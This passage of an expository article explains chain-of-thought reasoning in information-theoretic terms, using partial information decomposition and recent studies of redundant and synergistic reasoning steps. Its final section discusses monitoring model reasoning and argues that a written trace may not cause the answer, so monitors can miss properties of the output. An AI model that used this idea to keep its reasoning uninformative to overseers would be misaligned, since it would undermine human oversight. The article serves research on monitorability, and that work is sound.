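*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Math*, a 2025 workshop paper by Liang, applies the same inequality to whole traces. Liang treats the model as a chain from the question $X$ to the reasoning $Z$ to the output $Y$. By the data processing inequality, $Z$ has at least as much information about $Y$ as $X$ does, so the minimum error rate under Fano's inequality can be lower when predicting $Y$ from $Z$ than from $X$. The actual error rate may not fall with this minimum. Liang's experiment is more direct evidence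 that written steps help, since chain-of-thought prompting raised arithmetic accuracy from 4 to 70 per cent with one worked example and up to 90 per cent with four.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Two sources can inform a reader about an answer separately, repeat each other, or be useful only together. **Partial information decomposition** divides their joint information into four parts, none of them negative. For an answer $A$, a question $X$ and reasoning $Z$,

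$$I(A;X,Z) = R + U_X + U_Z + S.$$

$R$ is the redundant part, available from either source, $U_X$ and $U_Z$ are the parts unique to each, and $S$ is the synergistic part, which requires both. Each source alone provides its unique part and the redundant part:

$$I(A;X) = R + U_X, \qquad I(A;Z) = R + U_Z.$$

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, the earlier case in which $X$ and $Z$ are fair coins and $A$ is 1 when they differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about $A$, so $R$, $U_X$ and $U_Z$ are all 0, and the 1 bit that the coins give together is all synergy.

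The three equations usually do not determine the four unknowns. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent fair coin flips, and write $a\oplus b$ for the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$.

| $X$ | $Z$ | $A$ | Information from $X$, $Z$, both | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | $(a, b)$ | 1, 1, 2 bits | 1 bit unique to each |
| $(c, a)$ | $(c, b)$ | $(c, a\oplus b)$ | 1, 1, 2 bits | 1 bit redundant, 1 bit synergistic |

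Ordinary mutual information cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can information gain per step, which equals $U_Z + S$ and is 1 bit in both. Telling them apart requires an extra definition. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) starts from a measure of the redundant part and derives the others. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, start from the unique part. They define it as the smallest value of $I(A;X\mid Z)$ among all distributions that keep the real joint distribution of $A$ and $X$ and that of $A$ and $Z$.

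Liang reports strong synergy, meaning that reasoning and answers together provide more information than either alone. That description fits both rows of the table, although the first has no synergy. Liang also trained models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with written explanations, and found that adding a reward for synergy worked better than standard training or a reward based on mutual information.

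Halder and colleagues apply the decomposition to steps rather than tokens. One example, also used by Ton and colleagues, is the sum $3x + 2y$. If $x$ and $y$ are random whole numbers below 100,000, the total has about 18.7 bits of entropy. Either product, $3x$ or $2y$, gives about 2.1 bits of information about the total, and the two together give all 18.7, so at least 14.5 bits are synergistic. If the products were scored one after the other, the first would get 2.1 bits and the second 16.6, regardless of their order. This calculation leaves out the question, which states $x$ and $y$ and so determines the total alone.

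The test for whether a step in a real trace repeats earlier ones compares the step's redundant information with its unique and synergistic information. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each solution up to 50 times with different numbers, and a small separate model turns the text into vectors, which are sorted into 10 clusters. The decomposition then has to estimate the probabilities of 1,000 combinations of clusters from about 50 samples, which is far too few to be reliable.

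The method was right 61.9 per cent of the time on steps that annotators had marked for redundancy in PRMBench, compared with 51.6 per cent for simple text similarity and 48.4 per cent for a form of information gain. Halder and colleagues also found correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between trace length and the number of repetitive steps on GSM8K. Longer traces have more steps to count, so some correlation would appear even if the method flagged steps at random.

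### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A trace can be informative about an answer without causing it if the model has already worked out the answer internally. Liang's chain excludes this case by assuming that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, but a real transformer can attend to the question directly while it writes the answer.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that someone monitoring a model can detect a property of its output from its reasoning only if the reasoning and the output share information, and that even then they may fail to detect it.

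To test for causation, one could change a number in the middle of a trace, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes to match. None of these studies reports such a test, but Ton and colleagues' arithmetic data are suggestive. If the totals did not depend on the written products, then given Llama-3-8B's accuracy at each step, about 9 per cent of chains should have had a wrong product and a correct total, but only 1.2 per cent did. The model probably used the numbers it had written, although wrong products and wrong totals may have occurred together because some pairs of numbers were hard at every step.
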